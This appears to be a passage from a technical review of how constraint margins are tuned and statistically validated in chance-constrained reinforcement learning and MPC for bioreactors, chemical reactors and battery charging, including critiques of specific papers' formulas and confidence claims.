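If the search stops at the first score of 990 or better, noise also biases it towards margins that are too small. At 8.80 K the expected number of violations is 14, but the chance of seeing ten or fewer is almost one in five. The score that ended the search is therefore a poor estimate of the true probability, and the designer needs fresh runs and a confidence bound to check it.

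The secant rule can fail when the margins tested are far too large. For example, the tank will probably stay within its limit in all 1,000 runs at both 14 K and 16 K. These results would show that both margins are large enough, but not by how much. The estimated slope would be zero, so the secant rule would divide by zero.

Pan and colleagues tested the finished bioreactor controller on 400 runs, and none broke the nitrate limit. If the nitrate margin had satisfied its equation exactly, about four runs should have broken the limit, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. The search may have stopped on the flat part of the curve, or the margin on the product limit may also have kept nitrate down.

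F(b) can also flatten below the target. Once the margin is so large that no action meets the tightened limit, Pan and colleagues' search picks an action mainly by its predicted excess over that limit. A larger margin adds the same amount to every action's excess, so the actions keep the same order. With a single limit, the controller then behaves the same way at every larger margin, and if it is still not safe enough, the equation has no solution.

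The earlier conference version of the Q-learning work offers a way around the perfect scores. In it, Pan and colleagues write the tuning equation with the 99th percentile of the constraint value instead of the share of safe runs. The printed equation sets the sum of this percentile and the margin to zero. This has no solution in the tank, where each kelvin of margin lowers the percentile by a kelvin and the sum is always 9.3 K. Setting the percentile itself to zero does work. The percentile is 9.3 K at a margin of 0 and 5.3 K at a margin of 4 K, and a line through these two points gives the required margin of 9.3 K in one step. Starting from margins of 14 and 16 K gives the same answer, because the percentile still measures how far below the limit the hottest batches stay. Real processes won't give such a straight line, but the percentile still changes with the margin where the share of safe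 runs no longer does.

### Several margins at once

With two limits there are two margins to find, and each can affect both limits. A controller that feeds less nitrate also changes how much product and biomass the organisms make. Broyden's method, which dates from 1965, extends the secant rule to this case. It keeps a table J of estimated slopes, in which the entry in row i and column k is the change in the success rate for limit i per unit of margin k. Each round has three steps:

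1. Find the change in margins, Δb, that should close all the gaps to the target if J is right. This means solving JΔb = r, where r lists the gaps.
2. Simulate the controller with the new margins and record the actual change in the success rates, ΔF.
3. Correct J by the smallest amount that makes it agree with this result: J ← J + (ΔF − JΔb)Δbᵀ / (ΔbᵀΔb).

With one limit, the third step gives the slope of the line through the last two points, so the method becomes the secant rule.

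Suppose the tank also has a volume limit. The success rate for temperature is 6 points below its target, and the rate for volume is 3 points below. According to the current J, each kelvin of temperature margin raises the temperature rate by 2 points, each litre of volume margin raises the volume rate by 1 point, and neither margin affects the other rate. The method therefore adds 3 K and 3 L. In the new simulations, the volume rate reaches its target, but the temperature rate gains only 4 of the 6 points it needed. The correction to J attributes half of the 2-point shortfall to each margin. The estimated effect on the temperature rate is now a gain of 1.67 points per kelvin of temperature margin and a loss of 0.33 points per litre of volume margin. The next step adds 1.2 K to the temperature margin and leaves the volume margin unchanged.

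The loss of 0.33 points per litre may not be real, because a single step that changes both margins can't show which one caused the unexpected result. The method corrects such mistakes only as it takes steps in other directions. But it needs only one set of simulations per round, while measuring every slope again would take three sets for two margins.

The division also depends on the units. A change of 50 mg/L in the bioreactor's nitrate margin is numerically 10,000 times as large as a change of 0.005 in its product margin. Unless the designer rescales the margins, the correction attributes almost all of the error to nitrate. Dividing each constraint value by its limit would largely solve this problem.

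### A joint requirement with separate equations

Pan and colleagues state their requirement as a joint chance constraint, but they tune each margin until its own limit holds with probability 1 − ω. They say they did this for simplicity, and they cite methods for meeting the joint requirement.

With ω = 0.01, this guarantees only a 98% probability of satisfying two limits together, and 90% for ten. The bioreactor controller met the joint target, with violations in 1% of test runs, but only because no nitrate violations remained, so all the allowed violations could come from the product limit.

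The repair is to count runs by their single worst value:

C = max gⱼ,ₜ over all limits j and steps t

The oracle value at the start of a run is the worst value over its steps, and C is the largest of these values across the limits. A run therefore meets every limit at every step exactly when C ≤ 0. If a run stays 20 mg/L below the nitrate limit but exceeds the product limit by 0.001, C is +0.001 and the run counts as a failure. The limits' different units don't affect this count, which depends only on the sign of C. The share of runs with C ≤ 0 estimates the joint probability without any assumption about how the failures overlap.

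This leaves one equation for two or more margins, so there are usually many solutions. A large nitrate margin with a small product margin may give 99%, and so may the reverse. Broyden's method in its usual form needs as many equations as unknowns. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* avoids this problem by fixing the proportions between the margins in advance and using bisection to find a single number that multiplies them all.

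A designer could also keep the separate equations and allow each of two limits only half of ω, which is safe by Boole's inequality. This raises the margin for the tank's temperature limit from 9.3 to 10.3 K, which may be acceptable because it keeps the search simpler.

### Training a new policy for every margin

*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* uses the joint count from the start. A neural network takes the state and recent history and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The controller draws its action from this distribution instead of searching a Q-function. The training objective accounts for the limits by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever g + b is above zero. Changing the margin changes this objective, so each candidate margin requires a separate policy.

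The procedure starts by training a policy with no margin and simulating it. For each limit and each step, the initial margin is the distance between the average constraint value and a high quantile of it:

b⁰ⱼ,ₜ = (1 − δ) quantile of gⱼ,ₜ − mean of gⱼ,ₜ

The designer chooses δ, a small probability. For a single tank temperature with a standard deviation of 4 K and δ = 0.01, this gives a margin of 9.3 K directly. The general case takes more work, because a policy trained with a margin has different behavior and scatter, and because the quantiles are computed separately for each limit and step.

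For the bioreactor, that makes 24 initial margins, twelve for each limit. The procedure scales all twelve margins for a limit by a single multiplier, so it tunes two numbers rather than 24. The margins stay larger at steps where the process varies more. Pan and colleagues' margins are constant, so they can't shrink as a run nears its end, when there is normally less uncertainty about the rest of the run.

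Petsagkourakis and colleagues find the multipliers by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. They train policies for five initial pairs of multipliers and measure the squared gap between the joint success rate and its target for each pair. They use a lower confidence bound on the success rate rather than the raw rate. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the squared gap for untried multipliers, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. They next try the pair with the lowest value of the prediction minus three standard deviations, which favours pairs with a low predicted gap or a highly uncertain prediction.

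Each new policy starts from the previous one, which saves much of the training. The search needed no more than 13 outer iterations in their examples. But training one policy can take up to 200 updates with 1,000 simulated runs each, while Pan and colleagues need only 1,000 runs per candidate. In their second reactor, choosing an action takes about 0.03 seconds, so 1,000 runs of ten steps would take about five minutes if done one after another.

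Without margins, the policy met both bioreactor limits in 51% of runs. With margins, it met them in all 1,000 test runs, against a target of 99%. In a second test, a Gaussian process fitted to eight simulated batches replaced the process equations, and adding margins raised the share of runs that met the limits from 24% to 97%, against a target of 95%.

The squared gap doesn't show whether the margin is too large or too small. In the tank, a margin of 8.1 K puts the success rate about 1.1 points below the 99% target, and a margin of 16 K puts it 1 point above. Their squared gaps are almost the same, and the larger margin scores slightly better. Petsagkourakis and colleagues stop tuning once the squared gap is down to 0.0001, which is a gap of 0.01. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so with a target of 99% any margin that is too large passes this test. A policy whose bound is only 98% also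 passes, with twice the allowed violation probability.

In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray and colleagues replace the squared gap with a score that also counts reward:

score = (J − βσ) × exp(−cU)

J is the average reward, σ its standard deviation, U the squared gap, and β and c are constants. This score makes the search favor the more profitable of two equally safe sets of margins, and Mowbray and colleagues note that it is a smoother function to model. But it also lets reward make up for violations. With their settings of c = 1 and a 99.9% target, a policy with a 90% success rate has a squared gap of about 0.01, which lowers its score by only 1%. It would beat a policy exactly on target if it earned slightly more than 1% extra reward. To halve the score at 90%, c would have to be about 70. Mowbray and colleagues warn that a high c makes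 good margins harder to find, because the score is then close to zero almost everywhere else.

Their initial margins come from the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known variance. This generality makes the margins very large. For one limit and ω = 0.01, the margin is 9.95 standard deviations, or about 40 K in the tank. With their own three limits and ω = 0.001, it is about 55 standard deviations. The search therefore covers only multipliers between 0 and 1, which shrink these margins. The tank would need a multiplier of about 0.23.

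### When the margin changes and the Q-function does not

Retraining takes a lot of computation, but without it the controller can choose bad plans. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. At the first junction, one path leads safely to a reward of 2. The other leads to a second junction, where one path passes through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 and the other leads safely to a reward of 1.

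Ordinary Q-learning gives the second path a value of 3. If the designer forbids unsafe actions only after training, the controller still takes that path, but the reward of 3 is blocked and it can get only 1. Kalweit and colleagues apply the restriction during learning, so the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken over only permitted next actions. The value of the second path then drops to 1, and the controller takes the reward of 2.

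Pan and colleagues' Q-network has an advantage because its training runs already used the constraint networks. But by the end of training the margins were practically zero, so its predictions are based on the controller operating right at the limit later in the run. Suppose one recipe for the tank gives a reward of 10 if the last stage can reach 420 K but only 6 if it must stay below 411 K, while another gives 8 in both cases. A Q-network trained without a margin rates the first recipe higher. With a margin of 9 K, the controller starts that recipe and gets 6 instead of the 8 it would have got from the second.

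The constraint networks are out of date too. Their predictions of the worst value assume that later actions will also go up to the limit, so they may overstate the danger once a margin keeps those actions further from it. The tightened controller may also spend more time in states that were rare in the recent training data, where the predictions are less reliable. The tuning is still valid, because the simulated runs measure F(b) with these same networks, errors included, but the errors reduce the reward. This loss is probably small in the bioreactor, where the margin reduced the product by only about 2%, and could be larger in the second reactor, where it reduced the product by about a fifth.

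One remedy is to continue training with the margin the search found, so that both kinds of network learn from runs of the tightened controller. The designer would then have to tune the margin again, because changing the networks also changes F(b).

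## Checking that the promised probability is real

The search for a margin ends with a score, such as 990 safe runs out of 1,000. The true probability of a safe run may be lower because a thousand runs are a limited sample, the search tends to pick margins that were lucky in the simulations, and the plant may not behave like the simulator. More simulated runs can correct for the small sample and the luck, but not for an inaccurate simulator.

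### How many safe runs are enough

In 400 simulated test runs, Pan and colleagues' finished bioreactor controller broke a limit about four times, which fits their target violation probability of ω = 0.01. But if the true probability were 2%, there would still be a 10% chance of four violations or fewer.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, turns this kind of reasoning into a rule. If each run breaks a limit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at most k violations in S runs is

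P(at most k) = Σ C(S, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(S − i), summed over i = 0, …, k

where C(S, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of S. This chance falls as p grows. The bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to a small number ν. With any larger p, so good a result would have a probability below ν, and the designer rules those values out. For four violations in 400 runs:

| True violation probability | Chance of four violations or fewer |
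|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 2.3% | 5% |
| 2.9% | 1% |

Pan and colleagues' test therefore shows only that the true rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence (ν = 0.05), or 2.9% with 99% confidence. For their second reactor, they report violations in 9% of runs against a target of ω = 0.1. If the 9% also comes from 400 runs, the 95% bound is 11.7%, so the test doesn't confirm this target either.

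The confidence level 1 − ν is different from 1 − ω. The controller may break a limit with probability at most ω, and a controller that breaks limits more often than that has at most probability ν of passing the test by luck.

The tuning target has the same weakness as the final test. Ten violations in 1,000 runs is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. Pan and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, tuning the margin until the lower confidence bound on the share of safe runs, rather than the share itself, reaches 1 − ω. To show with 99% confidence that the violation rate is at most ω = 0.01, a test of 1,000 runs can have no more than two failures. Three failures would give only 98.99% confidence.

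A controller needs a larger margin to pass this test than to meet the requirement. In the heated tank, the 9.3 K margin that gives a violation rate of exactly 1% would pass the 1,000-run test only about once in 370 attempts. More runs bring the necessary margin down:

| Simulated runs | Violations allowed | Margin for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0 | 14.0 K |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12.2 K |
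| 10,000 | 77 | 9.9 K |

Judging by how long Pan and colleagues' controller takes to choose an action, 10,000 runs of their second reactor would take under an hour. An hour of computing is probably a much smaller sacrifice than running every future batch two kelvins cooler than necessary.

When no run fails, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^S = ν, and the number of clean runs needed is ln ν / ln(1 − ω). At 99% confidence, this gives 459 runs for ω = 0.01 and 4,603 runs for ω = 0.001. A tenfold smaller ω takes about ten times as many runs, while raising confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number.

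Anyone who programs the bound should be careful with the version in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*. Software usually solves the equation with the inverse of the beta distribution, and the standard lower bound on the share of safe runs is

F_lb = 1 − betainv(1 − ν, k + 1, S − k)

The printed formula has ν where the standard one has 1 − ν. With ten violations in 1,000 runs and ν = 0.01, the printed formula gives 99.5%. This cannot be a lower bound because it is higher than the observed 99.0%. The standard formula gives 98.0%.

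*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* repeats the formula, but its results suggest that the error is a misprint that did not affect the calculations. It lists a lower bound of 3.6% for a controller that stayed within its limits in 5.6% of 500 runs, whereas the printed formula would have given about 8% at 99% confidence.

### Choosing and testing on the same runs

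The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the designer fixed the margins before seeing the runs. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings of the margins, all with a true violation rate of 1.5%. Each setting gets 1,000 runs, so the expected count is 15 violations, but the counts vary by chance and the lowest of the 20 will be only about eight. There is a 92% chance that at least one setting has ten violations or fewer and appears to meet ω = 0.01. If the designer picks that setting and simulates another 1,000 runs, about 15 of them will break a limit.

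Applying the confidence bound to every candidate makes such mistakes much rarer, but it doesn't deliver the stated confidence. If all 20 settings had a true violation rate just above 1%, each would have a 0.27% chance of passing with at most two violations in 1,000 runs. The chance that at least one passes is then about 5%, although the designer believes it is at most 1%. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* uses this same bound to guide its search, but the stated confidence in the final policy would hold only if the policy had been chosen without looking at the runs used to compute the bound.

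The simplest remedy is to freeze the margin, simulate fresh runs and calculate the bound once. If the search used the same random disturbances for every margin to reduce noise, the final test still needs new ones. If the controller fails and the designer enlarges the margin and tests again, the second test is another chance to pass by luck. To allow for up to ten tests, the designer can use ν/10 in each. With ν = 0.01 and 1,000 runs per test, this lowers the number of permitted violations from two to one.

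The designer can also correct for the choice in advance and use the same runs for both choosing and testing. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) does this for M candidate controllers and K measures of performance by replacing ν in the Clopper–Pearson equation with ν/(MK). By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of the M × K bounds is wrong is then at most ν, so the designer may pick whichever candidate looks best.

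They tried this on an MPC controller for a chemical reactor with limits on its temperature, product concentration and production rate. Combining three values for each of three margins with two values of a penalty weight gave 54 candidates. They judged each candidate on two measures, the size of the constraint violations and the number of iterations the controller needed to find an action. For ω = 0.03 and a confidence of 99.9999%, with up to four runs allowed beyond the threshold, their formula requires 1,156 runs. It would require 945 for one candidate and one measure, so allowing for 54 candidates and two measures increases the number of runs by only about a fifth.

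With the largest temperature margin, 3 °C, the fifth-worst of the 1,156 runs had no violation. This shows that at most 3% of runs break any limit. Gracia and colleagues preferred a 1.5 °C margin, for which they could show only that at most 3% of runs exceed a small violation. In 1,000 fresh runs, the controller with this margin stayed within every limit 99.6% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the same controller without margins.

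The correction is valid only if the candidate margins are fixed before the runs. A search that uses earlier results on the same set of disturbances to pick each new margin doesn't meet this condition, so the margin it selects still needs a separate final test.

### When the simulator is wrong

Gracia and colleagues ran their controller on real industrial hardware but simulated the reactor, so their 3% applies to the simulated reactor. *Hybrid Gaussian Process Modeling Applied to Economic Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) states that the confidence bound in this type of guarantee holds for the real constraint if the simulated system, including any part fitted to data, correctly describes the real uncertainty.

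Counting violations on the plant would avoid the problem but takes far too long. Showing ω = 0.01 with 99% confidence requires 459 batches without a violation, which would take Pan and colleagues' bioreactor more than 12 years at ten days per batch. After 30 clean batches, or about ten months, the operator could claim with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 9.5%.

Plant data are more useful for checking the simulator than for estimating the violation rate. If measured concentrations keep falling outside the predicted range, the operator has evidence that the model is wrong long before there are enough violations to estimate their rate. But checking a small ω still requires some simulation, so the result depends on how the simulator treats the poorly measured parts of the process.

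### A simulator learned from 32 batches

In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray and colleagues learn the simulator from data and make the controller more cautious where the data are thin. Their example is a process in which microalgae produce the pigment lutein. The controller sets the light intensity and the nitrate inflow once a day for six days. It has to keep the biomass and the ratio of lutein to biomass below their maximums and the nitrate above a minimum, with a joint probability of 99.9%.

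They start with data from 32 batches. Each batch follows a different sequence of controls, and together the sequences cover the permitted range of light and inflow fairly evenly. They train three Gaussian processes on these data to predict the next day's biomass, nitrate and lutein from the current state and action.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and measures similarity with a function k. For a state and action v, the variance of its prediction is

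σ²(v) = k(v, v) − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k*

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Here k* lists the similarity of v to each data point, K holds the similarities among the data points, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. With a single noise-free data point and an initial variance of 1, the formula becomes 1 − ρ², where ρ is the similarity of v to that point. The standard deviation then falls from 1 to 0.44 if the similarity is 0.9, but stays above 0.99 if it is 0.1.

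Mowbray and colleagues checked the model by leaving out one batch at a time, training on the other 31 and predicting the whole left-out batch from its starting state and controls. The average errors were 2.5% for biomass, 4.3% for nitrate and 2.2% for lutein.

For each training run, the algorithm draws one plausible plant from the Gaussian processes. It draws the next state at random from the predicted distribution, then adds that state to the data as if it were an exact measurement. Later predictions in the same run must be consistent with it, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Bradford had used this sampling technique for MPC in *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019).

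Without this step, the simulator would be too optimistic. Suppose the model's error in daily lutein growth has a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the errors on six days were independent, they would partly cancel, and their sum would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 units. But a plant that grows faster than the model predicts will probably do so every day. If the error is the same on all six days, the sum has a standard deviation of 6 units.

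### The margin and the penalty

The margin for each limit is proportional to the Gaussian processes' standard deviation:

b = ξ √((1 − q)/q) σ

Here σ is the predicted standard deviation of the limited quantity, q is the allowed violation probability for that limit, and ξ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. Mowbray and colleagues divide ω = 0.001 equally among the three limits, so q is about 0.00033.

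The square root comes from the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality. Under this inequality, the probability that a quantity with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by δ or more is at most σ²/(σ² + δ²). Setting this bound equal to q and solving for δ gives the 55 standard deviations mentioned earlier. If the quantity were normally distributed, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough.

The difference is so large because the inequality has to hold for the worst possible distribution. In that distribution, the process is almost always 0.02 standard deviations below its mean but, once in 3,000 runs, jumps to 55 standard deviations above it. Hardly any reactor behaves like this. The nitrate at the start of a lutein batch, for example, averages 765 mg/L with a standard deviation of 9.6 mg/L, so a margin of 55 standard deviations would be about 520 mg/L, more than two-thirds of the nitrate in the tank.

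For a normal distribution, a multiplier ξ of about 0.06 would be enough to reach the required probability. But the inequality guarantees that probability only for ξ = 1, so once the search reduces the multipliers, only simulated runs support the claim of safety.

Even the full margin would not quite be enough to prove that the joint requirement is met. It applies the probability q to each limit on each day, so with three limits and six days, Boole's inequality guarantees a joint probability of only about 99.4% for the whole batch. The standard deviation also describes the uncertainty one day ahead, not the uncertainty that has built up since the start. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, describes a similar gap in some MPC methods, whose error bounds are accurate for one step but not for predictions over several steps.

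The other safeguard is a penalty for entering poorly known regions. It discourages the policy from exploiting places where the simulator is wrong in a profitable direction. At every step, the score that the policy maximises is

reward − ζ × predicted variance − κ × excess over the tightened limits

where ζ and κ are fixed weights. Mowbray and colleagues set ζ to 300 divided by each state's variance in the data. If the predicted standard deviation of one state is a tenth of its spread in the 32 batches, the policy loses 3 points at that step, while a whole batch earns only about 15. This should keep the policy close to the data.

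The two safeguards overlap because a large standard deviation also enlarges the margin. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the policy too cautious, but they expect tuning the multipliers to offset some of the effect.

### What 500 clean runs show

Mowbray and colleagues tested the finished policy on 500 plants sampled from the Gaussian processes, then on 500 runs of what they call the real process. The policy broke no limits in either test. The average objective, which mainly rewards lutein at the end of the batch, fell only slightly, from 15.29 on the learned model to 15.23 on the test process.

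The baselines were fixed sequences of controls, calculated in advance from the average parameter values. These open-loop sequences scored about 16.65 on the objective but stayed within the limits in only 4.8% to 6.8% of runs. The learned policy scored a little over 8% lower but broke no limits in 500 runs.

This is a large improvement, but it does not show that the policy meets the 99.9% target. At 99% confidence, 500 runs without a violation show only that the probability is at least about 99.1%, so the true violation rate could be nine times the allowed one. A policy with a violation rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, would still have an 8% chance of completing all 500 runs without a violation. Mowbray and colleagues list the lower confidence bound as 1.0, perhaps because of rounding. To establish the target, they would have needed about 4,600 runs with no violations, or about 6,600 with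 one, which should be feasible for a six-step simulation.

The "real" process was itself a simulation, which is a harder problem to fix. Mowbray and colleagues generated the test runs from equations with 5% uncertainty in the parameters, and the 32 training batches came from the same equations. The test therefore shows that the method can cope with the errors of a model learned from little data, but it does not cover a contaminated culture, a drifting sensor or anything else missing from the equations. Mowbray and colleagues also describe 5% as the low end of the uncertainty in such processes, and warn that the policy will probably do worse from starting conditions unlike those it trained on.

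Running the 32 batches on a real reactor would also be risky. Their control sequences cover the permitted range of light and nitrate inflow without regard to the three limits, so some batches could well break those limits. One reactor would need more than six months to run all 32. Mowbray and colleagues suggest that existing models of the process could help to design the experiments, but the method as tested applies its safeguards only to the finished policy.

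### One plant or many

Sampling a new plant for every run also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the policy breaks a limit in 1% of the simulated runs. This could mean that every plausible plant has a bad batch once in a hundred, or that one in a hundred plausible plants fails on every batch and the rest never fail. A factory has only one plant, so in the second case the operator has a 1% chance of owning a reactor that fails every time.

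A designer can tell these cases apart by simulating each sampled plant many times with different disturbances and starting states, and recording each plant's violation rate separately. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* describes a stricter approach, called robust in probability. The designer first constructs a set of models that contains the true one with high probability, then analyses the controller for every model in the set. This keeps the chance that the model is wrong separate from the chance of a bad run. The result still depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions about how smoothly the plant responds.

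New plant data can narrow the set of plausible plants. Mowbray and colleagues expect that operators could improve the model and the policy between batches. The operator would have to test every new policy on the latest model before using it. To keep the overall confidence at 99% over 100 updates, each test would need ν = 0.0001, which requires about 9,200 clean runs for ω = 0.001. That is only twice the number for a single test, and a computer can do the runs during a six-day batch.

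## Setting the margin during learning from the size of prediction errors

Pan et al. and Mowbray et al. set their margins in simulation, and those margins protect only the finished controller. Kandel and Moura's distributionally robust Q-learning is meant to keep a system within its limits while the controller is still learning on it, without a simulator or earlier data. The algorithm bases the margin on the size of the learner's past errors in its predictions about the limits, so the margin shrinks as the predictions improve.

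A learner may be able to find out which actions are unsafe only by taking them, and a tightened limit offers a way around this problem. Suppose a battery's voltage must not exceed 3.6 V, and a margin of 0.1 V makes the learner treat 3.5 V as the limit. It picks a charging current that it expects to produce 3.48 V, but the voltage rises to 3.54 V. The voltage has exceeded the tightened limit but is still 0.06 V below the real one, and the learner now knows that its prediction was 0.06 V too low.

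This works only if the margin is larger than the next error. If the prediction had been 0.15 V too low, the battery would have reached 3.63 V. Before the algorithm has seen the largest errors, it therefore has to estimate how large they could be.

### From prediction errors to a margin

Like Pan and colleagues, Kandel and Moura train a constraint function G for each limit, separately from the Q-function. But their G adds up the violations over the rest of the run instead of taking the worst value, and the algorithm can update it after every step without waiting for the run to finish. The target for G(s, a) is

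c + γ min G(s′, a′)

where c is the constraint cost of the present step and the minimum runs over the actions available in the next state. The minimum means that G assumes the safest possible continuation. A high current can therefore count as safe if the controller could still reduce it in time. This is reasonable as long as the controller checks the limits again at every step.

The TD error of G is this target minus the prediction:

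δ = c + γ min G(s′, a′) − G(s, a)

A positive δ means that the action turned out more dangerous than predicted. During learning, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The controller works out which actions are feasible, meaning that G(s, a) + b does not exceed the permitted total. It takes the feasible action with the highest Q-value or, when exploring, a random feasible action.
2. The algorithm updates the networks with the result.
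3. It computes the TD errors of the constraint functions and derives a new margin b from them.

The simplest margin would be a high quantile of the TD errors. For ω = 0.02, this is the value that 98% of the errors fall below. But a sample of 50 errors has a 36% chance of containing none of the largest 2%, so early in training this margin could easily be too small.

Kandel and Moura therefore make the margin large enough for every distribution of errors that is close to the observed one. They measure closeness by the **Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. For example, if all the observed TD errors are 0, a distribution with 98% of its errors at 0 and 2% at 0.5 is at a distance of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

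A Wasserstein ball contains all the distributions within a radius ρ of the observed one. In the example, a ball of radius 0.01 contains a distribution in which 2% of the errors reach 0.5, so the margin for ω = 0.02 has to be 0.5. With a radius of 0.001, that 2% can reach only 0.05, and the margin falls to 0.05. The worst case may include errors larger than any in the data. Kandel, Park and Moura (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems*, give this as their reason for preferring the Wasserstein distance to the φ-divergence they had used before, which only allows for errors of sizes that have already occurred.

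The radius depends on the number n of TD errors:

ρ = D √( (2/n) ln(1/ν) )

Here D is the width of the range of possible errors, and ν is the largest acceptable chance that the ball does not contain the true distribution. If errors can lie between −1 and 1, then D = 2, and with ν = 0.01 the radius is 0.61 for 100 errors and 0.061 for 10,000.

Even the smaller radius is too large to be useful. Moving 2% of the errors from 0 to 1, the largest possible value, takes only 0.02 of work, which is well within the radius. The worst case therefore includes this shift, and the margin becomes the largest error that the designer considers possible. In this example, the margin stays at that value until the learner has collected about 92,000 errors.

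Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, ran into the same problem when they planned the operation of electricity grids with uncertain wind and solar power. They developed the calculation that turns a Wasserstein ball into a margin, but they found this radius "overly conservative". With a reasonable amount of data, it gave little advantage over planning for the worst conceivable error. They replaced it with

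ρ = C √( (1/n) ln(1/ν) )

where C depends on the actual spread of the data. For normally distributed errors, C comes to about three standard deviations.

The table shows the margins each formula gives, in standard deviations of the TD errors, when those errors are normally distributed and ω = 0.02 and ν = 0.01. The calculation assumes, as Duan and colleagues do, that no error exceeds ten standard deviations.

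| Number of TD errors | Margin, radius based on range | Margin, radius based on spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

With unlimited data, both margins would fall to 2.3. A learner that charged a battery 25 times, taking 500 steps each time, would collect 12,500 errors. With the range formula, its margin would be ten standard deviations throughout. The margin would shrink as the predictions improved, but only because the standard deviation shrank. The factor of ten would be assumed by the designer, not learned from the data.

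In 2021, Kandel and colleagues switched to the constant C but kept the 2 from the older formula, which makes their radius about 41% larger than the one Duan and colleagues derived. Keeping the 2 may be a mistake, but a larger radius is safer.

### The battery experiment

Kandel and Moura tested the method on a simulated lithium-ion battery that has to charge quickly without exceeding 3.6 V. A higher current charges the battery faster but also raises its voltage, so the best policy operates at the limit. They trained ten controllers from scratch for 25 episodes each, with ω = 0.02.

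In his dissertation, *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Learning-Based Control With Applications to Energy and Mechatronic Systems*, Kandel (2023) counts 240 exploratory episodes after leaving out the first of each run. The voltage exceeded the limit in three of them, or 1.25%. Ordinary deep Q-learning, which has no constraint function, exceeded the limit frequently. It also charged badly, with six of its ten runs ending in a policy that applied no current.

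Three violations in 240 episodes are consistent with a true violation rate of at most ω = 0.02 but don't establish it. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, the rate could be as high as about 3.2% at 95% confidence. A rate of exactly 2% would produce three or fewer violations 29% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was at most 2% would have required no more than one violation in the 240 episodes.

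Even the 3.2% bound is somewhat uncertain, because it assumes that episodes are independent and equally risky. The 24 protected episodes of a run share a network that learns from one episode to the next, so a bad network could cause several violations in a row. The risk also changes as the networks and the margin change. The experiment therefore provides less evidence than 240 independent tests of a finished controller would.

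If episodes failed independently at a rate of 1.25%, about 26% of learners would break the limit at least once in their 24 protected episodes. That may be acceptable for a battery, which usually survives a brief excess voltage, but not for a reactor that can go into thermal runaway.

The margin is calculated for a 2% risk per prediction, which doesn't guarantee a 2% rate per episode. If each of 100 steps had an independent 2% risk, 87% of episodes would have a violation. The observed rate is far lower, perhaps because the margin was very cautious or because the battery was close to its limit for only part of each episode.

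The comparison with ordinary Q-learning also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the margin, because a constraint function with a margin of zero would already exclude many dangerous currents. A better test would compare the same learner with and without its margin, as Kandel and Moura did in their later work on MPC.

Kandel repeats the comparison on a more detailed electrochemical model, again with ten runs of each method. This battery has limits on its temperature and on the lithium concentration in the electrolyte at the negative electrode, so the learner needs a constraint function for each. Both batteries are simulated, and no one seems to have independently replicated either experiment.

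### The unprotected first episode

The count omits the ten first episodes, when the learner was least trained. A first episode has no earlier TD errors from which to compute a margin, so Kandel and Moura don't apply one. The constraint network is also untrained, so its predictions of which actions are feasible are close to guesses. If all ten first episodes had broken the limit, the total would be 13 violations in 250 episodes, or 5.2%.

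For some systems, such as a single reactor whose operator can't skip the first batch, the risk at the start matters more than any later risk. The method reduces risk once learning has begun, but the system needs other protection before then, such as an existing controller, a rough simulator or a small set of actions known to be safe.

Kandel and Moura (2020) take the last of these options in *Safe Learning MPC with Limited Model Knowledge and Data*. Their controller learns a model of a battery from scratch during a single charge of up to 500 one-second steps. They assume that currents of up to 25 A, out of a maximum of 40 A, are safe at the first step. After that, the controller uses its model's errors to update a Wasserstein margin at every step.

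In ten runs with ω = 0.025, the voltage exceeded its 3.6 V limit in 0.68% of steps on average, compared with 12.22% for the same controller without a margin. Charging took about 4% longer with the margin. Since the two controllers differed only in the margin, this comparison is better evidence for Wasserstein margins than the Q-learning experiment is.

However, when learning from scratch, the controller exceeded the limit at least once in seven of the ten charges, even though it had a margin from almost the first step. Five of those charges exceeded it for only a single second, but the worst was above the limit for 4% of its steps and reached 3.77 V. The controller met its target as an average over time steps but would have badly failed a joint chance constraint.

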